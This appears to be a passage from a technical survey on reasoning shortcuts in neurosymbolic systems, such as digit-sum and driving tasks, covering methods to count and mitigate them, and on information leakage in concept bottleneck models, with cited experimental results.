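Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. To prove that a task has a shortcut, one can present the shortcut, which anyone can check quickly. Nobody knows a comparably short proof that works for every task without shortcuts. They also show how to turn any logical formula into a concept task whose shortcuts correspond exactly to the ways of making the formula true. A fast general test for shortcuts would therefore also be a fast test of whether a formula can be true, and most computer scientists believe no such test exists. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, like the weighted model counting behind DeepProbLog.

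These results concern the worst case, and programs can still check many actual tasks. One such program, countrss, is part of *rsbench*, a collection of benchmark tasks that Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024. As Marconato and colleagues describe it, countrss represents a remapping as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each true concept value and a column for each learned one. A 1 in the row "pedestrian" and the column "red light" means that the extractor reports pedestrians as red lights. The program then writes a logical formula whose solutions are exactly the grids that give the right answer for every combination in the training data. For the car, the grid that swaps pedestrians and red lights is a solution. If the extractor reports red lights correctly but never reports a pedestrian, its grid is not a solution, because the car would not stop for a pedestrian when there is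 no red light.

A separate program, ApproxMC, estimates the number of solutions to within a chosen margin, with a chosen probability of success. The designer needs only the rules and a list of the concept combinations in the data, not a trained network. However, the number of possible remappings grows doubly exponentially with the number of concepts. To keep the formula manageable, countrss assumes a disentangled extractor, so its count can miss shortcuts that mix several concepts, and it would miss most of the 15 shortcuts for XOR.

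Takemura and colleagues instead use *answer set programming*, in which a programmer describes what counts as a solution and a solver searches for everything that fits. For the four-digit task, the program requires each output to have exactly one digit and each digit to belong to exactly one output. It also requires that n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. Finally, it excludes the intended mapping, so any solution that the solver still finds is a shortcut. If the solver finds none, the task has no shortcuts of this form.

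They applied this check to eight tasks from rsbench and stopped each search at 10,000 solutions. The first column of numbers is for mappings in which several outputs can share a value, and the second is for one-to-one mappings only.

| Task | Neural outputs | Shortcuts, shared values allowed | Shortcuts, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (sums of the digits 0 to 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
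| MNIST-EvenOdd (sums of even or of odd digits) | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

Each check took about half a second or less. The single shortcut for XOR matches the count above for a network that reads each bit separately.

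For the four tasks in the lower half of the table, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up examples instead of the full training data, and they reduced the Kandinsky task from 18 concepts to eight. More examples can only remove shortcuts, so a zero in the table also holds for the full data, but the large numbers could fall, possibly to zero.

They also tested a repair procedure that finds a shortcut, fixes one output at its intended value and repeats until no shortcut is left. On the digit tasks, it had to fix only one or two outputs. On BDD-OIA, it fixed all 21, which amounted to specifying every concept by hand. On SDD-OIA, it had not succeeded after 100 rounds, and neither had a version that chose the outputs at random.

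### How often trained systems learn shortcuts

The count shows how many fitting remappings training could produce, but training does not select among them at random. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues ran experiments with DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks to find out which ones it does produce.

The researchers first tested two tasks, the XOR of three bits and the sum of two handwritten digits, using training data that contained every combination of concepts. For each method, they trained models from different random starting points until 30 fitted the answers almost perfectly. On XOR, all of these models had learned a shortcut. On the sums, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss models and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks had learned one. With disentangled extractors, the figure fell to 0% for every method on both tasks.

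This contrast is less surprising given how many remappings fit the complete table of sums in each case. More than 10⁷⁸ fit if a network takes in both digits together, but only the identity fits if the same network reads each digit separately. The adder of Manhaeve and colleagues read its images separately, which helps explain why it could later add two-digit numbers. However, the percentages cover only models that fitted almost perfectly, so we can't infer from them how often an ordinary training run ends in a shortcut.

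In the next experiment, all the extractors were disentangled, but the data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. Since 2 + 4 and 1 + 5 have the same sum, a network can read even digits as odd ones and still add correctly. Marconato and colleagues measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it detects. The table gives averages over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

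| Method | F1 for sums | F1 for digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

Random guessing would score about 10 on the digits, so a score near zero means the networks had learned to misread nearly every digit in a consistent way.

The rule matters as well as the data. In another experiment, the models saw only three pairs of digits and learned either to add or to multiply them. After training on addition, the F1 score for the digits was 0.0 with all three methods. After training on multiplication, it was between 37.6 and 78.1. (The addition result is not entirely clean, because DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks scored only about 68 on the sums themselves. By the formal definition, a model with so many wrong answers has not learned a shortcut, just a poor solution.)

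The last test used BDD-OIA, the driving dataset with 21 concepts and four actions. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the actions alone and compared it with two systems that learned from human labels for the concepts. One was a network by Sawada and Nakamura that learns concepts and actions together. In the other, the extractor learned only from the concept labels, and DeepProbLog's rules then derived the actions.

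| System | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Sawada and Nakamura's network | 70.8 | 62.1 |
| Extractor with concept labels, then rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |

DeepProbLog had the best score for actions and by far the worst for concepts. For some actions, its extractor gave the same concept vector whatever was in the scene, like a car that reports every reason to stop as a red light. But shortcuts don't explain all of its errors. Even with concept labels, the other systems reached only about 60 for concepts, because the concepts are hard to recognise and some of the labels are poor. The lack of concept labels therefore accounts for roughly 20 points of DeepProbLog's shortfall. An F1 of 71.4 for actions is also far from a perfect fit, so the theorems apply only loosely to this experiment.

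### When the rules change

A shortcut that works under the rules the system was trained with can fail under other rules. In an emergency, the ambulance from the earlier example has to stop only for pedestrians. Of the 27 remappings that always give the right answer for the ordinary car, only four also do so under this emergency rule. These four read a red light with no pedestrian correctly and turn on "pedestrian" whenever there is one. With another eight, the ambulance would stop at red lights when it doesn't need to. With the remaining 15, it would drive on in at least one situation with a pedestrian in the road.

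These counts can't be read as probabilities, because training may favour some remappings over others. Marconato and colleagues give the ambulance as an example but did not test it.

A change of rules also exposes most of the shortcuts in the first digit task. Of the 60 digit assignments that fit 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, only four also give the right products, 20 and 6. Besides the correct reading, they are the ones that exchange 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both. (In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues say that the sums and products together leave only the correct reading, but they overlook these exchanges.)

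A shortcut does no harm if people need only the answers, the rules stay the same, and new inputs contain only combinations of concepts that also occurred in training. The network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both of its training sums right. But if it is shown a 2 and a 4, a combination that did not occur in training, it reads them as 4 and 3 and gives the sum as 7. In the XOR task, by contrast, the training data already contain every combination, so a network that inverts every bit never gives a wrong answer.

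## Which training methods secure the intended meaning?

To get correct concepts as well as correct answers, engineers have to change the training. A shortcut satisfies β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data, and engineers can make this condition stricter in four ways. They can cover more combinations g, write more informative rules β, add terms to the training objective so that a remapping has to do more than give the right answers, or build the extractor so that it cannot learn some remappings α. Labels for the concepts themselves are the most dependable remedy but usually the most expensive, so much of the research is about using few or none.

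### Covering more combinations

In the digit example, adding the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 reduced the number of readings that fit from 60 to one, without any digit labels.

But this holds only if the network reads each image separately. A network that takes in both images at once can give the shape 5 a different value in every pair. It has 10 ways to read the first pair, 6 for the second, 9 for 5 + 5 and 9 for 5 + 3, so 10 × 6 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 joint readings fit all four sums. (The number is higher than 60 because there are now more pairs to misread.)

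Even when the data contains every combination, shortcuts can remain, as in the car and XOR examples. Full coverage is also harder to get for driving than for digits, because an engineer can pair any two digits, but driving data contains only the combinations that occurred in front of the camera.

### Writing richer rules

If the rules are too weak to determine the concepts, we can add more. In the car example, Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that a red light and a green light never appear together. An extractor that has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light" would break this rule when a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light, because it would report a red light and a green light together.

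The rule excludes this exchange but leaves many other remappings. Six of the eight combinations of the three concepts can now occur, two that entail "go" and four that entail "stop". Without the new rule, the extractor can map each "go" combination to either "go" vector and each "stop" combination to any of six "stop" vectors, which gives 2² × 6⁴ = 5,184 fitting remappings. The rule reduces the permitted "stop" vectors to four, which leaves 2² × 4⁴ = 1,024. In one of these, the extractor labels a pedestrian at a green light as a red light and turns "green light" off, which satisfies the rule. The rule therefore prevents the extractor from confusing pedestrians with red lights only if something else has already secured the meaning of "green light".

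More rules of this kind would lower the number further, but for an unrestricted extractor it reaches one only when the rules permit a single concept vector for each answer in the data. BDD-OIA's four yes-or-no actions give at most 16 answers, while its 21 yes-or-no concepts give about two million vectors. The rules would have to forbid all but 16 of these vectors, and no true description of street scenes could do that. In arithmetic there are no rules to add, because the definition of a sum is already complete. Richer rules alone are therefore not enough for tasks like these, although they can reduce the effort other remedies require.

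A more practical way to strengthen the rules is to train one extractor on several tasks at once. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that this is equivalent to training on a single task whose rules are all the tasks' rules joined by "and", so a shortcut works only if it works for every task. The number of readings that remain depends on which tasks are combined. Adding the product to the sum still leaves four of the 60 readings, because neither depends on the order of the digits. Adding only a label for whether the first digit is larger leaves 5 × 3 = 15. Sum, product and comparison together leave one reading. The sum and the signed difference also leave one, since a + b = 9 and a − b = −1 have only one solution.

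In the experiment with three training pairs of digits, training on addition alone gave an F1 score of 0.0 for the digits, and training on multiplication alone gave at most 78.1. When Marconato and colleagues trained on both, without any digit labels, the score was 99.8 for DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss and 98.3 for Logic Tensor Networks. Sums and products don't depend on the order of the digits, but this need not be a problem if two pairs share a digit. In 4 + 5 and 5 + 3, for example, the shared shape must be 5, the only value in both pairs, so the other two shapes must be 4 and 3.

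Training on several tasks requires a set of answers for each task, and someone has to find tasks that separate the right concepts. For the car, the ambulance's emergency rule is such a task, and it reduces the 27 fitting remappings to four. But an ambulance in an emergency stops if and only if there is a pedestrian, so recording the correct action for each picture amounts to labelling the concept "pedestrian". According to Marconato and colleagues, nobody yet has an efficient method for constructing helpful tasks automatically.

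### Repair by added constraints

The repair procedure of Takemura and colleagues constrains one more output to its intended value in each round. Each new constraint excludes at least one shortcut and never excludes the intended mapping.

A learner that does not know the intended mapping can ask for the intended value of one output at a time. If each output has r possible values and k shortcuts exist beside the intended mapping, one question can at best divide the k + 1 candidates into r equal groups. The learner therefore needs at least log(k + 1) / log r questions in the worst case. In the four-digit example, there are eight candidates and four values, so the bound is 1.5. The learner thus needs at least two questions, and asking about n₀ and n₁ is enough. A good strategy is to ask about the output on which the remaining candidates disagree most.

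This bound does not apply to the repair procedure, which starts with the intended mapping. A single constraint can be enough, however many shortcuts exist, if they all give the chosen output an unintended value. But finding the smallest sufficient set from a given list of such constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does this quickly in every case.

The reduced Kandinsky task needed all eight of its outputs fixed, just as BDD-OIA needed all 21. On CLE4EVR the procedure had not finished after 100 rounds, although a version that chose outputs at random succeeded in 80% of runs with about seven constraints. This failure is hard to reconcile with the published description, in which each round fixes an output that was still free. A task with eight outputs should therefore need at most eight rounds, and SDD-OIA, which also failed, should need at most 21. The program used in the experiments presumably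 differs from the description, and the two failures are weak evidence of how hard the tasks are.

A constraint such as "n₁ is 1" specifies what one output should mean. It provides the same information as a concept label and adds no knowledge about arithmetic or traffic.

### Labelling the concepts

With *concept supervision*, people label some concepts in some training inputs, and the training objective adds the loss −log p for each label, where p is the probability the extractor gives to the labelled value. In the digit example, labelling the shape 4 also fixes the shape 5 and leaves six readings. Labelling the shape 3 as well leaves one.

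Two labels are enough here because the network reads each shape separately, so a label learned in one pair holds in every other. An unrestricted extractor has no such obligation. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato and colleagues derive how many remappings remain in that case. If M concept vectors entail an answer and people have labelled ν of them completely, the answer contributes the factor

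M^(M − ν)

to the number of fitting remappings. For the two-concept car, "go" contributes 1 and "stop" contributes 3^(3 − ν). Labelling one, two or all three of the "stop" combinations reduces the 27 remappings to 9, 3 and 1. The number of labelled combinations needed to exclude every shortcut therefore grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations, which doubles with each yes-or-no concept. A real network may well generalise from the labelled combinations to the others, but the theory does not guarantee it.

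A large pretrained model can supply the labels, which saves people work but introduces that model's mistakes. Another way to reduce labeling work is to choose carefully what to label, for example by asking people about the concepts on which the extractors in an ensemble disagree.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use *prototypes* so that they need only a few labelled examples per concept. As Marconato and colleagues describe the method, a network first turns each image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The prototype of a concept is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The probability of each concept for a new image depends on how close the image's point is to each prototype. If the probabilities are proportional to e^(−distance), for instance, a shape at distance 1 from the prototype of 4 and distance 3 from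 that of 5 is a 4 with probability 0.88. An extra training term pushes the network to classify the labelled examples correctly.

If the images of each concept form a separate cluster, one labelled example per concept reduces the number of shortcuts as much as full concept supervision would. An unlabelled 4, for example, gets the same interpretation as the labelled 4 near it. The assumption of separate clusters is reasonable for handwritten digits, but more doubtful for a concept such as "obstacle", which covers things that look nothing alike, and for scenes in which many concepts occur together.

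### Training terms that need no labels

*Reconstruction* requires the system to reproduce its input from the concepts. A second network, the decoder, receives the concepts and some extra variables for style, such as the slant of the handwriting, and the objective penalises differences between its output and the original. If the extractor maps both 3 and 4 to 4, the decoder has no information about which digit to draw. Perfect reconstruction therefore rules out every remapping that merges two different concept vectors. It cannot rule out a remapping that only renames them, because the decoder learns the new names. In the digit example, reconstruction leaves 36 of the 60 readings.

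For an unrestricted extractor, reconstruction reduces the number of concept mappings that fit each answer with M concept vectors from M^M to M! (that is, M × (M − 1) × … × 1). For the parity of three bits, four vectors lead to each answer, so the total falls from 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576. When Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on this task with a reconstruction term, it learned to redraw its input but still had the wrong concepts. Reconstruction does reduce the number of labels needed, since labelling ν of the vectors for an answer leaves (M − ν)! mappings. Complete labels for six of the eight bit combinations, three for each answer, would then be enough, whereas all eight would need labels without reconstruction. These guarantees assume that the style variables carry only style. If they also record which digit is in the picture, the decoder can draw it without using the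 concepts.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), by Takemura and Inoue, represents the logic program with matrices and also aims at a one-to-one match between the network's outputs and the program's symbols. They describe the reduction in shortcuts as an empirical result. In their counts, a one-to-one requirement by itself removed every shortcut in two of the eight tasks they examined and left at least one in each of the other six.

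*Contrastive learning* has a similar effect to reconstruction and is easier to train. The training objective rewards the extractor for assigning the same concepts to slightly altered copies of an image, such as shifted or rotated ones, and different concepts to other images. This discourages the extractor from assigning the same concept to shapes that look different, although there is no theorem about how many shortcuts it removes. The alterations must also leave the correct concept unchanged, which rules out turning digits upside down because a 6 would become a 9.

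An *entropy term* needs even fewer resources. The program averages the extractor's outputs over a batch of inputs and penalises the average if it is uneven, so that the extractor does not use a few concept values for everything. The version that Marconato and colleagues tested is zero only if all values are equally common. If the four shapes of the digit example are equally common, the correct reading uses four of the ten digits and gets a penalty of about 0.40. The other 35 one-to-one readings get the same penalty, and readings that merge shapes get a larger one. The term favours the same readings as reconstruction, but it also pushes the extractor towards digits that never occur in the data.

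*Smoothing* prevents the extractor from becoming certain of any concept vector, which limits the concept loss. If every vector keeps a probability of at least 0.05, the loss on the true vector is at most −log 0.05, or about 3, whereas an extractor that is certain of the wrong vector has infinite loss. But the extractor may still make the same mistake, only with less confidence. The even mixture of "red light alone" and "pedestrian alone" satisfies the smoothing term and still stops the car for every pedestrian. Smoothing also penalises an extractor that is certain and correct, so it conflicts with concept labels and reconstruction, which both reward certainty.

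### Reading objects separately

The remaining remedy is to change the extractor so that the same network processes each digit separately. It then cannot swap the left and right digits or let its label for one depend on the other. The disentangled extractors avoided every shortcut this way on complete data for digit sums and three-bit parity. The network also needs fewer examples, because it learns from every digit in every position. This change has little downside when the input already comes in separate pieces.

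The objects in a street scene are not already separated. An engineer would need boxes drawn around them, or a detection program such as YOLO to find them, and a detector makes mistakes. Even perfect boxes would leave the labels ambiguous. Suppose one network labels each box "red light", "pedestrian" or "other", and a car stops if any box has one of the first two labels. The network can then give red lights either of those labels, and pedestrians too, so 2 × 2 = 4 readings fit. Separating the objects prevents the network from mixing up information from different boxes, but it can still label a pedestrian "red light". Preventing that would require each *concept* to depend only on its own true value, which is harder to build into a network than a set of boxes.

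### How the remedies compare on digits

Marconato and colleagues compared several remedies on the task with eight pairs of even digits and eight pairs of odd ones. All the models read the digits separately. The table gives the average F1 score for the digits over ten runs.

| Added to the training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
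| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy term | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy worked. The failure of reconstruction is what the theory predicts. By the count of Takemura and colleagues, exactly one of this task's 35 shortcuts is one-to-one. It reads every even digit as an odd one and vice versa, and reconstruction has no objection to it. (The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues nevertheless lists reconstruction as preventing all shortcuts on digit sums, which does not fit these results.)

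The success of the entropy term with labels also makes sense, because the term favours readings that use all ten digits. Only two such readings remain, the correct one and one that swaps even and odd digits, and a single correct label rules out the swap. But the same argument applies to reconstruction with labels, which scored only 1.9 with DeepProbLog and 0.2 with Logic Tensor Networks. The counts describe the best possible fit, which these models evidently did not reach. One reason may be that the researchers chose the training settings for accurate sums, as is usual in the field, rather than for good concepts.

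Semantic Loss did worse than DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks with the best combinations. The researchers attribute this to its separate answer output, which can produce correct sums whatever the concepts are. That output may also explain why its F1 for sums stayed above 99 throughout. With reconstruction alone, the F1 for sums fell from 85.1 to 79.8 for DeepProbLog and from 98.1 to 76.3 for Logic Tensor Networks.

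### Why the driving task resists

Marconato and colleagues tested the entropy term and concept labels with DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA. The entropy term raised the F1 for concepts from 39.4 to 48.1 and the F1 for actions from 71.4 to 72.1. Concept labels raised the F1 for concepts to 60.5 but lowered the F1 for actions to 68.2. Using both gave 61.7 for concepts and 68.3 for actions. Labels therefore improved the F1 for concepts far more than the entropy term did, but it remained well below the scores above 95 on digits.

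The labels are part of the problem, because concept supervision can only secure the meaning that the annotators' labels express. In many pictures where a left turn was possible, annotators had marked the concepts that permit it as absent. The extractor learned to mark them absent too, and it continued to give very different left-turn scenes the same concept vector.

The less demanding remedies rely on properties of digit datasets that street scenes lack. A decoder can redraw a handwritten 4, but to redraw a pedestrian it first has to separate the person from the background, which may require outlines or boxes for the objects. The entropy term assumes that concept values are about equally common, which is roughly true of digits in a balanced dataset but false of pedestrians. The 100 combinations of two digits produce 19 possible sums, so each sum gives a good deal of information about the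 digits, whereas four actions give very little information about 21 concepts.

An overview by Marconato and colleagues lists ten remedies but reports tests on BDD-OIA for only four: concept labels, prototypes, entropy terms and the self-generated labels of Abductive Learning. None of the four prevented all shortcuts. The six without a listed test on this dataset include multi-task training, reconstruction and separate processing of objects. Finding an effective remedy that needs few labels is still an open problem, according to Marconato and colleagues, who advise engineers to label the distinctions that a later task will depend on. An ambulance, for example, has to distinguish a pedestrian from a red light, which an ordinary car may never need to do.

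## Can a concept's value carry more than its name says?

A concept label records whether something is present, while the extractor outputs a number. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.9 both round to "yes" and so match the label "yes", but a later module that learns from data may learn to treat them differently. The car's rule is fixed, so it cannot learn such a distinction.

The best-known systems with a learned module of this kind are *concept bottleneck models*, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. People label both the concepts and the answer for every training example. An extractor maps the input to the concepts, and a second network, the predictor, takes the reasoner's place and maps the concepts to the answer. The concepts are called a "bottleneck" because the predictor receives nothing else. In one task, the system used ten concepts, such as bone spurs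 and a narrowed joint space, to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays. In the other, it used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, to identify 200 species of birds in 11,788 photographs.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two networks:

- In *independent* training, the extractor learns from the concept labels, and the predictor learns from the same labels instead of the extractor's outputs. The two networks work together only after training.
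- In *sequential* training, the extractor learns first, and the predictor then learns from its outputs.
- In *joint* training, both learn at once by minimising the answer loss plus λ times the concept loss, where the engineer chooses the weight λ.

The table gives each system's typical error in the arthritis grade (root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 3) and the share of birds it misidentified.

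| Training | Error in x-ray grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the x-rays. On the birds it lowered accuracy, but joint training recovered most of the loss. Koh and colleagues point out that joint training can adjust the concepts to suit the task.

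### How a number becomes a code

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the presence of fur and a tail does not distinguish them. But if the extractor gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs, the predictor can tell cats from dogs by comparing the two probabilities.

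Even a single concept's value can carry extra information. Suppose the extractor gives "fur" a value of 0.6 for cats and 0.9 for dogs. Both values round to 1, which is correct because both animals have fur, but the predictor can still learn that values above 0.75 mean "dog". Researchers call it *leakage* when a concept's value contains information beyond the meaning of its name and the next module uses that information.

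Joint training rewards leakage. If cats and dogs are equally common, a predictor given only the fact that an animal has fur can only guess, and its loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the fur value is 0.6 for one species and 0.9 for the other, the predictor's loss can fall almost to zero. The concept loss, however, rises from almost zero to the average of −log 0.6 and −log 0.9, which is about 0.31. The total loss therefore falls whenever λ is below 0.69 / 0.31, or about 2.2. Values of 0.98 and 0.99 raise the concept loss by only 0.015, so they lower the total loss for any λ up to about 46, provided the predictor is sensitive enough to distinguish them. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

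Concept labels do not prevent a concept's value from carrying extra information, because they only require it to contain information about the concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses two terms from information theory to describe the difference. A representation is *sufficient* if it retains all the information about a concept, and *minimal* if it contains nothing else. Training on concept labels encourages sufficiency but not minimality.

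### The experiments that established leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reduced the x-ray bottleneck to one concept at a time and compared each model with an "oracle", a predictor given the true value of the same concept. The oracle's error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, barely worse than the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts. So a single number, nominally about bone spurs or the joint space, contained most of the information about the grade that the model could extract.

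Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only safe method. Their sequential models did come close to the oracle, but they were slightly better than it for nine of the ten concepts. (Noise in the labels might explain this, because most of them came from a single radiologist.)

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training can leak extra information into concept values. They trained an extractor to recognise the digits 4 and 5, using images that contained neither, so the correct output was always "no". A second network then used the two outputs to predict whether each digit was odd or even. Half of the digits were odd, so true concept values would have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the network reached 69%.

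The extractor was not trained to encode whether a digit is odd or even, since its training ended before that task began. But its probability for "4" depends on how far an image lies from the learned boundary between fours and other digits. The probability therefore indicates roughly where the image lies relative to other images, and this position happens to carry information about whether the digit is odd or even. The amount of information that leaks this way depends on the network's design and training.

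In a second experiment, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and people labelled the signs of only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, counting ties as half. When the two labelled signs agree, which happens half the time, they determine the label. When they disagree, the label depends on the third sign, and a predictor that has only the two signs must guess. A tie occurs when the two signs disagree in both the "yes" case and the "no" case. This has a probability of 0.25, so the best possible AUC from the two signs is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. A predictor given the two true signs scored exactly that. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, so its two outputs must also have carried the third sign.

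The researchers tried two plausible remedies, but both failed. They added a third, unlabelled output to hold the missing sign, but it did not do so consistently across runs. They also tried *concept whitening*, which removes the correlations between concepts, but they could still predict every concept from the representation of any other, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on one another.

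### Measuring leakage

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ add about the label y once the true concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits. In the cat and dog example, knowing that the animal has fur leaves one bit of uncertainty, and the value 0.6 or 0.9 removes it, so the leakage is one bit. In the experiment with odd and even digits, an accuracy of 69% implies at least 0.11 bits of leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the same formula to compare graded concepts with their hard, yes-or-no versions. In practice, the two uncertainties are difficult to estimate from limited data.

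*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a simpler test for leakage. Two linear classifiers predict the label, one from the true concepts and the other from the learned ones. Each starts with a single concept, and the rest are added one by one. The leakage score is the average amount by which F1 is higher with the learned concepts than with the true ones, counting any shortfall as zero and rescaling so that the maximum is 1. The paper's example of leakage is a model that recognises men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

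*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two more measures for four designs. *Concept-task leakage* is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. *Interconcept leakage* is how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. The models were trained on concepts from a discovery procedure, and each figure comes from a single run.

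| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| A vector for each concept (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| A probability distribution for each concept (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The richer representations of CEM and ProbCBM leaked about twice as much about the label as the plain one, which makes sense because they have more room for extra information. ECBM's apparent success in the last row comes from predicting the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts therefore don't need to carry extra information, and they do not explain its answers. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage more broadly, to include such bypasses. One of its examples is the network by Sawada and Nakamura that Marconato and colleagues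 tested on driving scenes.

Concept-task leakage and the F1 test can also give low scores even when information is leaking. Both compare predicted with true concepts, so if the extractor often gets the concept wrong, the loss of legitimate information can offset the leaked information. The conditional formula avoids this because it measures only the information that the predictions add to the true values.

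### Correcting a concept by hand

One advantage of a bottleneck is that a person can correct its concept values. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the x-ray, she can change that concept's value, and the predictor computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

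Because of leakage, correcting a concept's value can make the prediction wrong. Suppose the animal classifier is given a photo of a cat in poor light and assigns "fur" a value of 0.3. The predictor outputs "cat", since the value is below 0.75. A person notices the fur and sets the concept to 1, and the predictor now outputs "dog", because it had learned to use the value to tell cats from dogs. Koh and colleagues observed this effect in an x-ray model trained jointly with λ reduced to 0.01, where replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

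Corrections can also give the predictor values that were absent from its training inputs. A sequential or joint predictor is trained on the extractor's outputs, which may rarely be exactly 0 or 1, whereas an independent predictor is trained on true values. Without corrections, the independent model did slightly worse than the others on the x-rays, but it did better once all ten concepts were correct. In the replication by Margeloiu and colleagues, the independent predictor had an error of only 0.16 when it received the true values of all ten concepts.

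In the bird task, the sequential and joint predictors received raw concept scores, which had no fixed value for "true". Koh and colleagues therefore corrected a concept by setting its score to the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Corrections worked better when they trained a joint model on probabilities instead, but that model's error without corrections was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used raw scores.

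High concept accuracy does not guarantee that corrections will help. When Koh and colleagues replaced the x-ray predictor with a linear one, corrections became less effective, for reasons they could not explain. The two models had predicted concepts and grades with similar accuracy before any corrections.

### Thresholds, side channels and more concepts

An obvious way to try to prevent leakage is to pass on only "yes" or "no" for each concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the classes. With graded concept values, the model classified the data accurately, which was possible only through leakage. When the values were rounded to "yes" or "no", its accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected without leakage.

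The hard models of Havasi and colleagues use a similar idea but keep the extractor's uncertainty. The predictor trains only on true yes-or-no concept values. For a new input, the system computes an answer for each possible concept vector and averages the answers, weighted by each vector's probability. DeepProbLog computes the same sum, but with rules instead of a learned predictor. Because the predictor never trains on the probabilities, it cannot learn to read extra information from them.

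Hard models are less accurate. A hard model with only the concepts "fur" and "tail" has to guess between cats and dogs, and in the task with three signs it cannot exceed an AUC of 0.875. Havasi and colleagues identify a second reason that a concept's value can carry extra information, which is that extractors usually predict each concept independently. If such an extractor is unsure whether an animal has fur or scales, it may give each a probability of 0.5, which implies a probability of 0.25 for the impossible combination of both. They let the extractor predict the concepts in sequence instead, so that once it has predicted fur, it can rule out scales. They report that this improved both the concepts and the effect of corrections.

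Thresholding a concept's value to yes or no does not completely prevent it from carrying extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, revealed more about the digit images than one might expect. Ten such cuts can distinguish up to 1,024 regions. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that hard models, which use yes-or-no concepts, can leak information through concepts that are irrelevant to the task.

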